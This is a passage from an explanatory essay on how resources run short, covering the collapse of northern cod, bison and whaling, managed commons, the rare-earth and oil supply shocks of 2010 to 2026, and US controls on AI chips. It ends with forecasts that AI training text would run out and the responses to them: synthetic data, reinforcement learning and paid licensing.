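This label makes the recovery look more complete than it is. The department has repeatedly lowered its estimate of the size at which the stock is most productive, and the threshold for "healthy" falls with it. By the assessment's figures, the threshold is now about 475,000 tonnes. In the late 1970s, managers aimed for 1.2 to 1.8 million tonnes. Even according to the assessment, the stock's status has improved by more than the change in biomass supports. Oceans North's *New DFO definitions don't mean Northern cod population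 is healthy* (2025) objected to the change of definitions. In June 2026, ILR Today carried a statement by Oceana Canada, another conservation group, that the stock was showing signs of recovery but was not rebuilt.

The cod fishery is still small, with reported catches of 28,000 tonnes in 2025, about 3.5% of the 1968 peak. Many crews turned to snow crab after the moratorium, and Forward reports that crab earned the province $708 million in 2025, compared with $62 million for northern cod. But not everyone went back to work. In Port Union, a fish plant that had employed about 1,000 people reopened for shrimp with 200.

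Neighbouring stocks have done worse. In 2025, northern Gulf cod were at 30% of the limit below which a stock is in the "critical zone", according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock Status Update of Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua)* (2026). Cod off Newfoundland's south coast show no sign of recovery, Fagan reports in *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (2026).

### Bison and whales

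North America had 25 to 30 million bison in the sixteenth century and fewer than 100 by the late nineteenth. Hunters took more than a century to eliminate them east of the Mississippi, but killed the last 10 to 15 million on the Great Plains in just over ten years. Taylor (2011), in *Buffalo Hunt*, argues that a European tanning method started the slaughter on the Plains by making bison hides usable as industrial leather.

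Anyone could hunt the bison, and the price of hides hardly changed with the number for sale because they were sold into the much larger world market for leather. In a small local market, so many hides would have lowered the price, and some hunters would have quit. Instead, hides kept their value until the herds were gone, so the price did not slow the killing, and buyers could not tell from it that bison were running out. Tanneries could go on using cattle hides, but the peoples of the Plains, who had depended on bison for food, clothing and shelter, had no comparable replacement.

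Whalers killed nearly 3 million whales in the twentieth century, far more than in the age of oil lamps, although whales are often cited as an example of a substitute arriving in time. Kerosene began to replace whale oil in lamps in the 1850s, but whalers then acquired steam-powered boats, explosive harpoons and, in the 1920s, factory ships that could process whales far from land. Chemists also found a way to harden whale oil for use in margarine.

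Trevor Branch and colleagues estimated in 2004 that Antarctic blue whales had fallen from about 239,000 to about 360 by 1973. In Gordon's model, hunting should have stopped when blue whales became too rare to pay for a voyage. But ships that went south for the more numerous fin whales could still kill any blue whale they met. The International Whaling Commission's early quotas made this worse by counting one blue whale as equivalent to two fin whales and setting no separate limit for blue whales. The commission did not agree to a moratorium on commercial whaling until 1982, when vegetable oils had long been a cheap alternative to whale oil.

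### Commons that people managed

A resource can be shared without being open to everyone. The biologist Garrett Hardin blurred the distinction between shared and open resources in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture where each herder gains the full value of an extra cow but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so they all add cows until the pasture is ruined. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that William Forster Lloyd had made the same point in lectures in the 1830s. Karpoff thinks Gordon and the economists who followed him described the problem more accurately than Hardin did.

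Hardin's solutions were private property or government control. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that users had often managed shared resources themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. Neighbours could easily check this, and outsiders had no right to the pasture. Ostrom found that lasting commons tended to have clear boundaries, reliable monitoring and penalties that increased for repeat offenders. She also described fisheries where users had failed to agree on any limits. Northern cod would have been hard to manage this way, because thousands of fishers from many ports were pursuing fish that nobody could count.

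A higher price increases the reward for cheating on such arrangements, but it also makes a well-managed resource worth more. Copeland and Taylor's *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons* concludes that some countries start to manage a resource effectively only once its price is high enough, while others cannot do so at any price. Gordon's result that doubling the price halves the stock therefore applies only if the rules stay the same.

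### Mines that emptied

Some owned deposits have also run out. Nauru, a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres, had exceptionally rich phosphate. A British company began mining it in the 1900s, and Britain, Australia and New Zealand later ran the industry together, mainly to supply their farmers with cheap fertiliser. In the early 1960s officials expected the phosphate to last about another thirty years. Nauru became independent in 1968 and soon took over the mines. The main deposits lasted roughly a decade longer than forecast, and by the time they ran out mining had stripped about 80% of the island.

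Farmers bought phosphate from other countries. Nauruans were among the richest people in the world in the 1970s, but their government lost much of the trust fund meant to replace the mining income, partly through bad property deals and a failed London musical. Owning the phosphate let Nauru collect the rent from it after independence, but the country could stay rich only by investing that rent well.

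Greenland's cryolite ran out with much less harm. Aluminium smelters dissolve their raw material in molten cryolite, which lets them work at under 1,000°C instead of over 2,000°C. The only large natural deposit was at Ivittuut, in south-west Greenland, where the mine closed in 1987 and the settlement is now deserted. Manufacturers had already learned to make cryolite from fluorspar, a common mineral, so aluminium production kept growing.

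The reserve-to-production ratio predicts exhaustion better for a single well-surveyed deposit than for a whole material. Much of the growth in world reserves comes from mines elsewhere, which does not help a town or country that depends on one deposit.

### The end of seafood by 2048

In 2006 the marine ecologist Boris Worm and colleagues published a study of ocean biodiversity in *Science*. They counted a fished species as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its recorded maximum. By this measure, 29% of fished species had collapsed by 2003. When they extended the trend, it reached 100% in 2048, and newspapers reported that seafood would run out that year.

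Small catches do not prove that there are few fish. A government may have restricted fishing, as the United States did for haddock on Georges Bank, off New England, and the stock may be growing as a result. Comparing each catch with the highest on record can also create a trend where none exists. Even if catches only fluctuate at random, the record will tend to rise as the series gets longer, so more of the later catches will fall below a tenth of it.

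Ray Hilborn, a fisheries scientist, was one of the study's strongest critics. In 2009 he, Worm and their co-authors published an analysis based on estimates of the fish stocks themselves. They found that 63% of the assessed stocks still needed rebuilding. But the rate of fishing had recently fallen in five of the ten ecosystems they studied closely, and in seven of the ten it was at or below the level that would give the largest sustainable catch. The paper did not repeat the 2048 date.

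Quotas help explain the improvement. In 2008 Christopher Costello and colleagues compared more than 11,000 fisheries and found that those with tradable individual quotas were about half as likely to have collapsed as the others. The true effect could be smaller, because governments may have chosen healthier fisheries for quotas and the study used the same catch-based definition of collapse as Worm's. In 2020 Hilborn and colleagues found that stocks with scientific assessments were increasing on average. Where management was less developed, fishing was about three times as intense and stocks were half as large.

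Worm's team was right that overfishing was widespread, and it still is. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization classed 35.5% of marine stocks as overfished in 2025. The team's mistake was to combine all these fisheries into one curve and assume that none would recover.

### When the warnings came true

Crews in these fisheries gained nothing by catching less, which is the clearest difference between the fisheries and most of the world's copper or oil. This alone was not enough to cause a collapse, since cod survived four centuries of open-access fishing before trawlers could catch them faster than they bred.

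Better search technology increased oil reserves but brought the cod shortage closer. Seismic surveys found oil that nobody knew was there, while sonar helped fishers find cod faster without adding to the stock. Anyone comparing another resource, such as the open web, to a fishery would first have to show that what one user takes is no longer there for the next.

Prices gave little warning where buyers had alternatives. Leather buyers had cattle hides, and fish buyers could get cod from Iceland and Norway. The people who stood to lose most lived near the resource and had too little influence on the world market for their losses to affect the price. A steady price is therefore weak evidence that a resource is plentiful when it supplies only a small part of a larger market.

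The best cod warnings came from people who compared separate measures of one stock and asked why the results differed, whereas the 2048 projection extended a single trend in global catches. Good evidence did not guarantee a response. In 1989 the Canadian government had an estimate that justified halving the catch, but doing so would certainly have caused layoffs within months, to prevent a collapse that its own advisers did not yet think was close.

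## Scarcity made by governments: rare earths, oil and chips, 2010 to 2026

Canada helped exhaust its northern cod by setting fishing quotas too high, but a government can also cause a shortage of something plentiful by setting a quota very low. China did this with rare earths in 2010, and by late 2011 their prices had risen 10- to 45-fold, although no important deposit had run out.

### Why China refines the world's rare earths

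Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Manufacturers use small amounts of them in magnets, catalysts, lamps and lasers. Neodymium goes into the strongest permanent magnets, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps those magnets working in a hot motor.

Together the rare earths make up at least 150 parts per million of the Earth's crust, compared with about 55 for copper. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Rare Earth Elements* explains that they seldom collect in ore rich enough to mine, so most supply comes from a few places. The Survey still expected reserves and undiscovered resources to be large enough to meet demand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements* (2013).

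Separating rare earths from one another is harder than finding them. Refiners dissolve the ore and mix the solution with a solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. If each step doubled the ratio of one element to the other, ten steps would turn an equal mixture into one that is 99.9% pure, because the ratio would reach 1,024 to 1. Real plants need hundreds of steps because they separate more than a dozen elements and cannot throw away what each step leaves behind. Most ores also contain thorium, so the waste is radioactive.

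China began promoting its rare-earth industry in 1975, according to *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025). From 1985 it refunded export taxes, and in 1990 it barred foreigners from owning mines. It also had low wages, lax environmental rules and, in the south, clays that are the cheapest source of the scarcer "heavy" rare earths. Between 1990 and 2000 Chinese output grew from 16,000 to 73,000 tonnes a year, while output elsewhere fell from 44,000 to 16,000. Plants in France and Japan began to close, as did Mountain Pass in California, once the world's main source. By 2009 China was mining 98% of the world's rare earths.

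### The quota cut of 2010

China had reduced its rare earth export quotas by about 12% a year since 2005. In July 2010 it cut the quota for the second half of the year by 72%, saying it wanted to curb illegal mining and pollution. On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near islands that both countries claim. Japan detained the captain, and traders soon reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. China denied ordering an embargo, and the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston later argued that Japanese import figures did not clearly show one.

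Prices peaked in mid to late 2011. Terbium and europium, two of the most expensive rare earths, became about ten times as expensive, while cerium, one of the cheapest, became 45 times as expensive. The quota probably explains part of the difference, because it limited total tonnes and not each element separately. If the right to export a kilogram became worth $50, for example, exporters would add $50 to the price of a kilogram of any rare earth. Cerium that used to cost $5 would then cost eleven times as much, while terbium that used to cost $500 would cost only a tenth more. Terbium's actual tenfold rise must therefore have had other causes too. One was the fear that supplies would stop, which led many Japanese companies to hold on to their stocks or add to them.

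Buyers also learned to use less of the rare earths. In January 2011 General Motors applied for a patent on a coating process that cut the dysprosium and terbium in a magnet by at least 20%. By 2016 Toyota had reduced the dysprosium in its Prius. Smugglers had been taking rare earths out of China for years, and some exporters avoided the quota by mixing rare earths with a little iron and selling the result as an alloy, which the quota did not cover until May 2011.

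New mines took longer. Lynas, an Australian company, opened a separation plant in Malaysia in 2013, and the American company Molycorp rebuilt Mountain Pass. Both produced less than they had planned.

In March 2012 the United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada took China to the World Trade Organization. China defended the shortage it had caused by arguing that it was conserving an exhaustible natural resource. The panel rejected this defence in 2014, concluding that the quotas served industrial policy, and China dropped them in 2015. Molycorp, which had borrowed heavily when prices were high, went bankrupt that year, and its Mountain Pass mine closed again until 2018. Lynas survived, partly because lenders backed by the Japanese government were willing to wait for repayment.

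### Did the market blunt the weapon?

Eugene Gholz, a political scientist who had advised the Pentagon on industrial policy, argued in a 2014 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations that China had gained little from its near-monopoly on rare earths. Investors had noticed the dependence on one country and were already paying for mines in California and Australia before the quota cut. Chinese exporters made money by evading the rules, so the government had trouble enforcing them. Many users found they could manage with less or none. Gholz concluded that other governments should not panic over such threats. *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, his later paper with Llewelyn Hughes, treats the episode as close to a best case for sanctions and finds that buyers still avoided most of the cost.

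The timing supports him. Prices began to fall in 2011, more than three years before the quotas ended, and exporters did not use up their quotas that year or the next. Alfaro and colleagues give the new mines less credit, attributing the later fall in prices mainly to China relaxing its restrictions, with some help from foreign producers and from inventions that reduced demand. On this evidence, users did more than miners to end the shortage.

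Alfaro and colleagues also found that, after the shortage, industries outside China that depended on rare earths took out more patents on using them efficiently, and their exports grew faster than those of other industries. An industry whose sensitivity to rare earths was one standard deviation above average gained about 0.35 percentage points of export growth a year between 2010 and 2018. This effect is small, and other changes in those years could have contributed to it. In their economic model, the restriction does considerable damage to other countries if technology stays the same, but almost none if companies can respond by inventing. Companies invent in this way only if they expect the shortage to last or return. The surge in patents disappeared after 2015, once China had lifted the restrictions.

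### The licences of 2025

On 4 April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. A Human Progress commentary cited the events of 2010 as proof that markets could quickly undermine China's leverage.

This time factories stopped within weeks. China's magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets. Exports recovered over the summer, after the United States and China agreed to a truce.

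In October China extended its controls to all the heavy rare earths, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026). It also claimed the right to license some goods made abroad with Chinese material. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China suspended these measures for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the latest extension lasts only until 10 January 2027. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), China has also suspended until 27 January its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, except for military use.

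The suspension does not cover the April controls. American officials said in November 2025 that China would issue general licences that in effect removed those controls. The U.S. Geological Survey (2026) notes in its entry on yttrium that the controls were still in force a month later and that only selected exporters had received general licences. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) described the licensing as still in force in December 2026.

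### Why heavy rare earths and magnets were harder to replace

Rare earth mining had spread since 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* lists 2025 output of 270,000 tonnes in China, 51,000 in the United States, 29,000 in Australia and 22,000 in Burma. But the American and Australian ore contains mostly light rare earths. Most heavy rare earths come from clays in southern China and across the border in Burma, and Burmese miners send their output to China for separation.

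China also makes about 94% of rare-earth magnets, and in 2023 it banned the export of its processing technology. A company outside China therefore needs suitable ore, a separation plant and a magnet factory, and each is of little use without the other two. Other countries still have far to go, judging by the price of dysprosium, which was $2,100 a kilogram in North America in July 2026, according to S&P Global's *USA Rare Earth produces dysprosium, NdPr from recycled magnets* (2026). USA Rare Earth had just become one of a handful of Western producers able to separate heavy rare earths, and it had $1.6 billion of federal backing.

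Carmakers can replace the rare-earth magnets in electric motors with ordinary ferrite ones, but the motors would then be about 30% heavier. They had probably already made the easiest cuts in their use of dysprosium after 2010.

Licences are harder to evade than quotas. Under the quota, anyone willing to pay enough could usually find a seller. A licence specifies the buyer and the use, so officials can approve sales to one customer and refuse them to another, and they can ask applicants for details of their business.

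The events of 2025 show a limit to Gholz's account of 2010 without refuting it. It takes years to find substitutes and build separation plants, but a car factory can run out of magnets in weeks. A restriction can therefore win concessions before buyers can adapt, even if it would fail over five years. Japan released the trawler captain in September 2010, less than three weeks after arresting him, although nobody can show that rare earths were the reason.

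### Oil that could not leave the Gulf

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and tankers almost stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Tankers had been carrying about 20 million barrels a day of crude oil and refined products through the strait, a fifth of what the world uses. By early April the flow had fallen to 3.8 million, according to Axios' *Iran war projected to bring first oil demand drop since COVID* (2026). Gulf producers filled their storage tanks and then had to shut their wells. The IEA estimated that in April their output was 14.4 million barrels a day below its pre-war level and world supply was down by 12%.

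The IEA's March 2026 *Oil Market Report* called this the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. The disruption had almost nothing to do with how much oil exists. Waters, in *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out*, reports that the agency expects supply to average 4.8 million barrels a day less in 2026 than in 2025. That is about 1.75 billion barrels over the year, or a thousandth of the world's reported reserves.

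North Sea crude cost about $72 a barrel before the war and peaked at more than $120 in April. An interim agreement between the United States and Iran brought it down to about $82 in June, but it rose again to $105 when the fighting resumed in July. On 13 November it was $95.71, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026).

Stored oil replaced part of the lost supply. In March the IEA's members agreed to release a record 400 million barrels from their emergency reserves, but this equaled only 20 days of normal oil traffic through the strait. World Oil's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand outlook as Hormuz reopening nears* (2026) reported that by June government stocks in the rich countries were at their lowest since 1990.

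Consumption had to fall to close the rest of the gap. World oil use was 5 million barrels a day lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, and 3.8 million lower in the third, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026). Only some of this drop was a response to price. Airlines also cancelled flights because airports in the Middle East had closed, and petrochemical plants in Asia cut production because their raw materials had not arrived.

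The IEA repeatedly lowered its forecasts for the year. The table gives the expected change from 2025, in millions of barrels a day.

| Date of forecast | Change in demand, 2026 | Change in supply, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | +0.85 | – |
| March | +0.64 | +1.1 |
| April | −0.08 | – |
| May | −0.42 | – |
| June | −1.1 | −3.9 |
| August | −1.6 | −4.3 |
| November | – | −4.8 |

Geologists and engineers could have done little to improve these forecasts, because the main unknown was how long the strait would stay closed. The IEA acknowledged this in the headline of its long-term outlook, *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* (2026), which continues "its duration will determine the scale of the change".

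Supply recovered much faster than new oilfields could have replaced it. Evans reports that world output rose by 4.1 million barrels a day in June, when some tankers could sail again. Supply fell short again after the ceasefire collapsed, and in July 8.3 million barrels a day of Gulf output was still shut in, according to the IEA's August report. By October the flow through the strait was back to 11.8 million barrels a day. Some tankers were crossing with their tracking signals off, and exporters were sending more oil through pipelines that avoid the strait. The IEA now expects supply to exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2026, although the war is unresolved.

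Some effects may outlast the closure. In the IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans*, the agency's head, Fatih Birol, compares the likely change in investment to what followed the oil shocks of the 1970s. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution says in Inside Climate News' *Global Oil Demand Falls for the First Time Since COVID* that the disruption was frightening enough to change what governments and consumers do. This is plausible, since the 1970s shocks led to lasting oil savings. But drivers and governments will have less reason to save oil if the surplus the IEA expects in 2027 makes it cheap.

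### American controls on AI chips

The United States has deliberately created a shortage of AI chips in China. In October 2022 it banned the sale to China of chips that exceeded limits on how fast they calculate and exchange data with other chips. The ban covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, which most leading AI developers were using or about to use. Nvidia designed versions for China that exchanged data more slowly, the A800 and H800, but Washington banned those too a year after the first ban. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's calculating speed. The government stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

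Chinese developers responded partly by economizing, as magnet-makers had. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reserved part of each chip for managing data traffic, which made up for some of the speed Nvidia had removed from the connections between chips. The final training run would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, and the model competed with leading American ones.

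DeepSeek still regarded the controls as a handicap. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. In the technical report for V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the best American models because it was trained with less computation. Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The controls probably slowed Chinese progress but did not stop it. How much they slowed it is hard to tell, because China might have been behind anyway and because Chinese companies got around the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies could also rent chips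 in other countries.

The effect on Chinese chip-making is just as disputed. The United States and its allies also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, still produced a fairly advanced processor for Huawei's phones in 2023 by using older machines in a slower, more wasteful process. Huawei's AI chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so it links more of them together. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 chips could outperform Nvidia's best 72-chip system while using about four times as much power. Plentiful electricity can therefore replace some of the missing chip technology.

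Quantity was a bigger problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of the controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia had sold China roughly a million H20s in 2024. Many of Huawei's chips also contained parts that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for another company, unaware that they would go to Huawei.

Opponents of the controls say the restrictions created a protected market for Nvidia's Chinese rivals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had gone from 95% to zero. Defenders reply that China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022. Both points are sound. The controls gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy domestic chips, which subsidies had not done, but they also denied Chinese factories the machines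 to make enough of them.

In the rare-earth case of 2010, interest in alternatives to Chinese supplies faded when China dropped its quotas. Chinese chipmakers, by contrast, kept their customers when Washington allowed H20 sales again in 2025, because Chinese officials told companies to avoid the chip.

### Forecasting a restriction

The exhaustion-time formula cannot predict this kind of shortage, because neither the stock nor the growth rate matters much. A forecaster needs to know who could cut off the supply, what they would gain, how much buyers have stockpiled and how long a replacement would take. Others besides national governments can restrict supply. Websites can block the programs that collect training text, and local voters can reject a data centre. A sound forecast would give the probability of a restriction and a range for how long it would last. It would seldom name a year,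 because China's quota cut and the closing of Hormuz each took effect within weeks and followed no trend in output.

Building a replacement for restricted supply is risky because a restriction can end as quickly as it began. Suppose a new mine takes three years to open and then needs an average price of $100 a kilogram over ten years to pay for itself, leaving interest aside. If the metal sells for $200 during a restriction and $60 afterwards, the mine breaks even only if the restriction lasts through about the first 2.9 years of production, or nearly six years from the decision to build. China's sharply reduced quotas lasted less than five years, and prices fell well before the quotas ended.

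A supplier can exploit this by relaxing its restrictions whenever foreign mines are close to opening. Buyers' governments can respond by guaranteeing miners a minimum price. In July 2025 the Pentagon promised MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, a ten-year minimum price of $110 a kilogram for its neodymium and praseodymium. The guarantee keeps the mine open if China floods the market, but American taxpayers pay the difference whenever the market price falls below $110.

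## The forecast that AI would run out of training text, 2022 to 2026

The best-known forecast of a shortage in AI compares a stock of text with the growing amount that developers use, much as Jevons compared British coal with the growth of steam power. The predicted shortage does not depend on an embargo or export ban. Epoch AI published the first version of the forecast in November 2022, about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a very different version in 2024.

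### The 2022 version

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) sorted text by quality, classing it as high-quality if it had already passed a filter such as an editor, a scientific reviewer or readers' votes. They estimated that the world had about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion, based on the amount of text in digitised books, scientific papers and public computer code. The largest training dataset at the time held about 2 trillion words. Datasets were growing by more than 50% a year, while the stock of high-quality text was growing by only 4% or 5%.

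The team's median forecast was that in 2024 a single dataset would be as large as the whole stock of high-quality text. They considered this almost certain to happen before 2027 if trends continued. They expected lower-quality text, such as ordinary social media posts, to last until between 2030 and 2050.

The researchers did not conclude that AI would stop improving. They called their assumptions unrealistic because the calculation left out text written by AI models and more efficient use of data. In a poll, Epoch AI staff gave about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training by 2040.

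### The 2024 version

Two years later, Villalobos and colleagues based their estimate on the whole indexed web. They chose 100 words whose usual frequency they knew, looked up how many pages Google listed for each, and used the counts to estimate a total of about 250 billion pages. At roughly 2,000 tokens a page, that is 510 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

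The team then reduced the total because much of the web is too low in quality to train on, and increased it because developers can train a model on the same text several times with little loss. This left an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The team expected the stock to reach about 400 trillion by 2028.

To project demand, the team combined past growth in datasets with a calculation based on computing power. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Earlier research had found that a given amount of computing produces the best model when there are about 20 tokens per parameter. If C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, then

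C = 6ND and D = 20N, so D = √(20C/6)

The best dataset size therefore grows with the square root of the computing used for training, so if computing grows fourfold, the dataset should double. For a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, the best size would be about 408 trillion tokens, or roughly the entire effective stock.

The date is easy to reproduce. The largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so they reach 400 trillion when

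10 × 2.4^t = 400

t = ln 40 / ln 2.4 ≈ 3.69 / 0.875 ≈ 4.2 years

Counting from the start of 2024, that gives early 2028, which matches the team's median year of 2028. The team's 80% range was 2026 to 2032. With the 3.7-fold growth that Epoch AI gives elsewhere, the same calculation gives 2.8 years, or late 2026.

Commercial choices also affect the date. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run, so developers often use more than the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. Meta used about ten times the recommended ratio for one version of its Llama 3 model. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that a single dataset would use the whole stock of text by 2027 if leading developers settled on five times the ratio, or by 2025 if they settled on a hundred times.

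### Reserve growth without new text

Between the two versions, the estimated stock of usable text grew from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. Hardly any of the increase came from new writing. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model better than collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate about fivefold. They had also found that models can train on the same text more than once, which raised it by a further factor of two to five.

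The growth in usable text closely resembles reserve growth in oil. The 2022 estimate covered something like reserves, the part of the web that developers then knew how to use. Better filtering made more of the web usable, as steam injection made more of the oil at Kern River recoverable. Reusing text in training has no equivalent in oil, since a barrel can be burned only once. Price also mattered less than it does for oil, because most of the text was free.

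The enlarged stock moved the median date by only four years, because use that grows 2.4-fold a year multiplies thirtyfold in 3.9 years.

The 2022 forecast was right about demand. In April 2024, almost exactly at the median forecast date, Meta announced that it had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the original estimate of the entire high-quality stock. Developers still had text to use because that estimate was far too low. Jevons, by contrast, estimated the stock of coal about right but got the growth rate wrong.

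### Sutskever's case for peak data

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever told a conference in Vancouver that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". Pre-training is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. His reason was that computing power was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*).

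Sutskever's argument holds even if the supply of text keeps growing. Pre-training had been an unusually safe investment because companies could increase computing and text together and be confident of a better model. Factories can make more chips every year, but the supply of text on the web can't grow as quickly. If a dataset already contained all the usable text, making it 2.4 times larger the next year would take at least 14 times as much new text as the web adds in a year, even if the web grows by 10%.

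His comparison of text with fossil fuel fits this point well. People spent decades writing the web for their own reasons, and AI developers collected most of what they wanted within a few years. But the comparison wrongly suggests that the supply must then decline. Because text is reusable, "peak data" would be a plateau, not the long decline that Hubbert drew for oil.

Sutskever also expected AI progress to continue. In the same talk, he said superintelligent machines were obviously coming, and suggested that AI could generate new data or compare several answers before choosing one. A year later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the data was still "very clearly finite", although Google's Gemini team seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training. He also doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and thought the field needed new ideas.

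### Ferguson and Levin's reply

By then, many people were talking about text as if it were a mineral. Tamay Besiroglu, a forecaster at Epoch AI, compared its use to a "literal gold rush" (O'Brien, 2024, *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck'*). Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, joked that developers might avoid lopping the top off every mountain.

Ferguson and Levin accepted the comparison with oil but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that developers had used the cheapest data because AI had few commercial uses before ChatGPT, just as oil companies had turned to shale only when prices were high. Once a better model could earn billions, they argued, developers would pay for undigitised archives, company records, and new recordings of skills such as surgeons' hand movements.

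Their estimate of the available data is the weak part of the argument. They wrote that search engines cannot reach 96% to 99.8% of online data, and that the "proven reserves" of expensive data were orders of magnitude larger than what developers had used. Most of this material is at best a resource rather than a proven reserve, because a company's database may contain little that would improve a language model, and a hospital may have no right to sell its records.

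Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed social media platforms and messaging services each held about a quadrillion tokens of private text. Even if a developer could use all of it, this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. In practice, rival companies own different parts of it, and using people's private messages would seriously violate their privacy.

Writing enough new text would also be impractical. The team calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. For the oil argument to apply to data, higher spending would have to buy something more useful than ordinary prose.

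### Larger datasets and synthetic text

Leading American developers mostly keep the size of their datasets secret, but companies that release their models for download often publish it. In April 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba said it had trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. That is 2.4 times the figure for Llama 3 a year earlier, which matches the annual growth that Villalobos and colleagues had projected. Published datasets then fell behind the trend. The Chinese developer Zhipu used 28.5 trillion tokens for GLM-5, released in February 2026, when the trend from Llama 3 would have given about 75 trillion. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the companies with the most computing power may have used much more text without disclosing it.

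These totals also include material left out of the forecast. Alibaba used one AI model to read text from scanned documents, which is close to the costly extraction Ferguson and Levin had in mind. It used other models to write textbooks, questions and computer code.

Models could produce a great deal of this synthetic data. OpenAI said in 2024 that its models were generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. The main worry was that models would learn from one another's mistakes. O'Brien quotes Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, who compared training on such data to photocopying a photocopy. In experiments, models trained repeatedly on their own output became more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human writing reduced the damage.

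Synthetic data worked best where a computer could check it. Nature describes AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems from 100 million synthetic examples, without human demonstrations. A computer can discard a false proof before it enters the dataset, but it has no comparable test for whether a short story is dull. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be strange if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in.

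### Training by trial and reward

Developers also expanded reinforcement learning, a kind of training that needs much less text. A model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to correct answers. The developer has to supply problems and a way to check the answers, but nobody has to write out the solutions.

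In January 2025, DeepSeek took a model that had finished pre-training and trained it further using only this kind of practice, with no worked examples. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

Reinforcement learning reduces the need for text by using more computing. Sutskever told Patel that each attempt can be very long and teaches the model relatively little, and that by late 2025 companies were reportedly using more computing for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. The shortage may therefore have moved from text to chips and electricity, much as Crookes feared that a shortage of nitrate might become a shortage of power. Human writing is still needed, since DeepSeek's model had learned from trillions of tokens of text before reinforcement learning began.

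People still have to write good problems and decide what counts as a good answer, especially in law or medicine, where no program can check the result. A new industry grew up to supply this work. In October 2025 Mercor, an American company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train AI, said it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day in total, at an average of over $85 an hour. This is the best evidence for Ferguson and Levin's argument, because it shows that demand had made it profitable to produce new data, though in small quantities.

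### What text costs

Developers also began paying for writing they had once taken without asking. The prices in the table come from the parties to the deals or from press reports.

| Buyer and source | Year | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Reddit posts | 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| OpenAI, News Corp newspapers | 2024 | More than $250 million over five years |
| Microsoft, HarperCollins books | 2024 | $5,000 a title for three years |
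| Amazon, The New York Times | 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| Anthropic, settlement with authors | 2025 | $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book |
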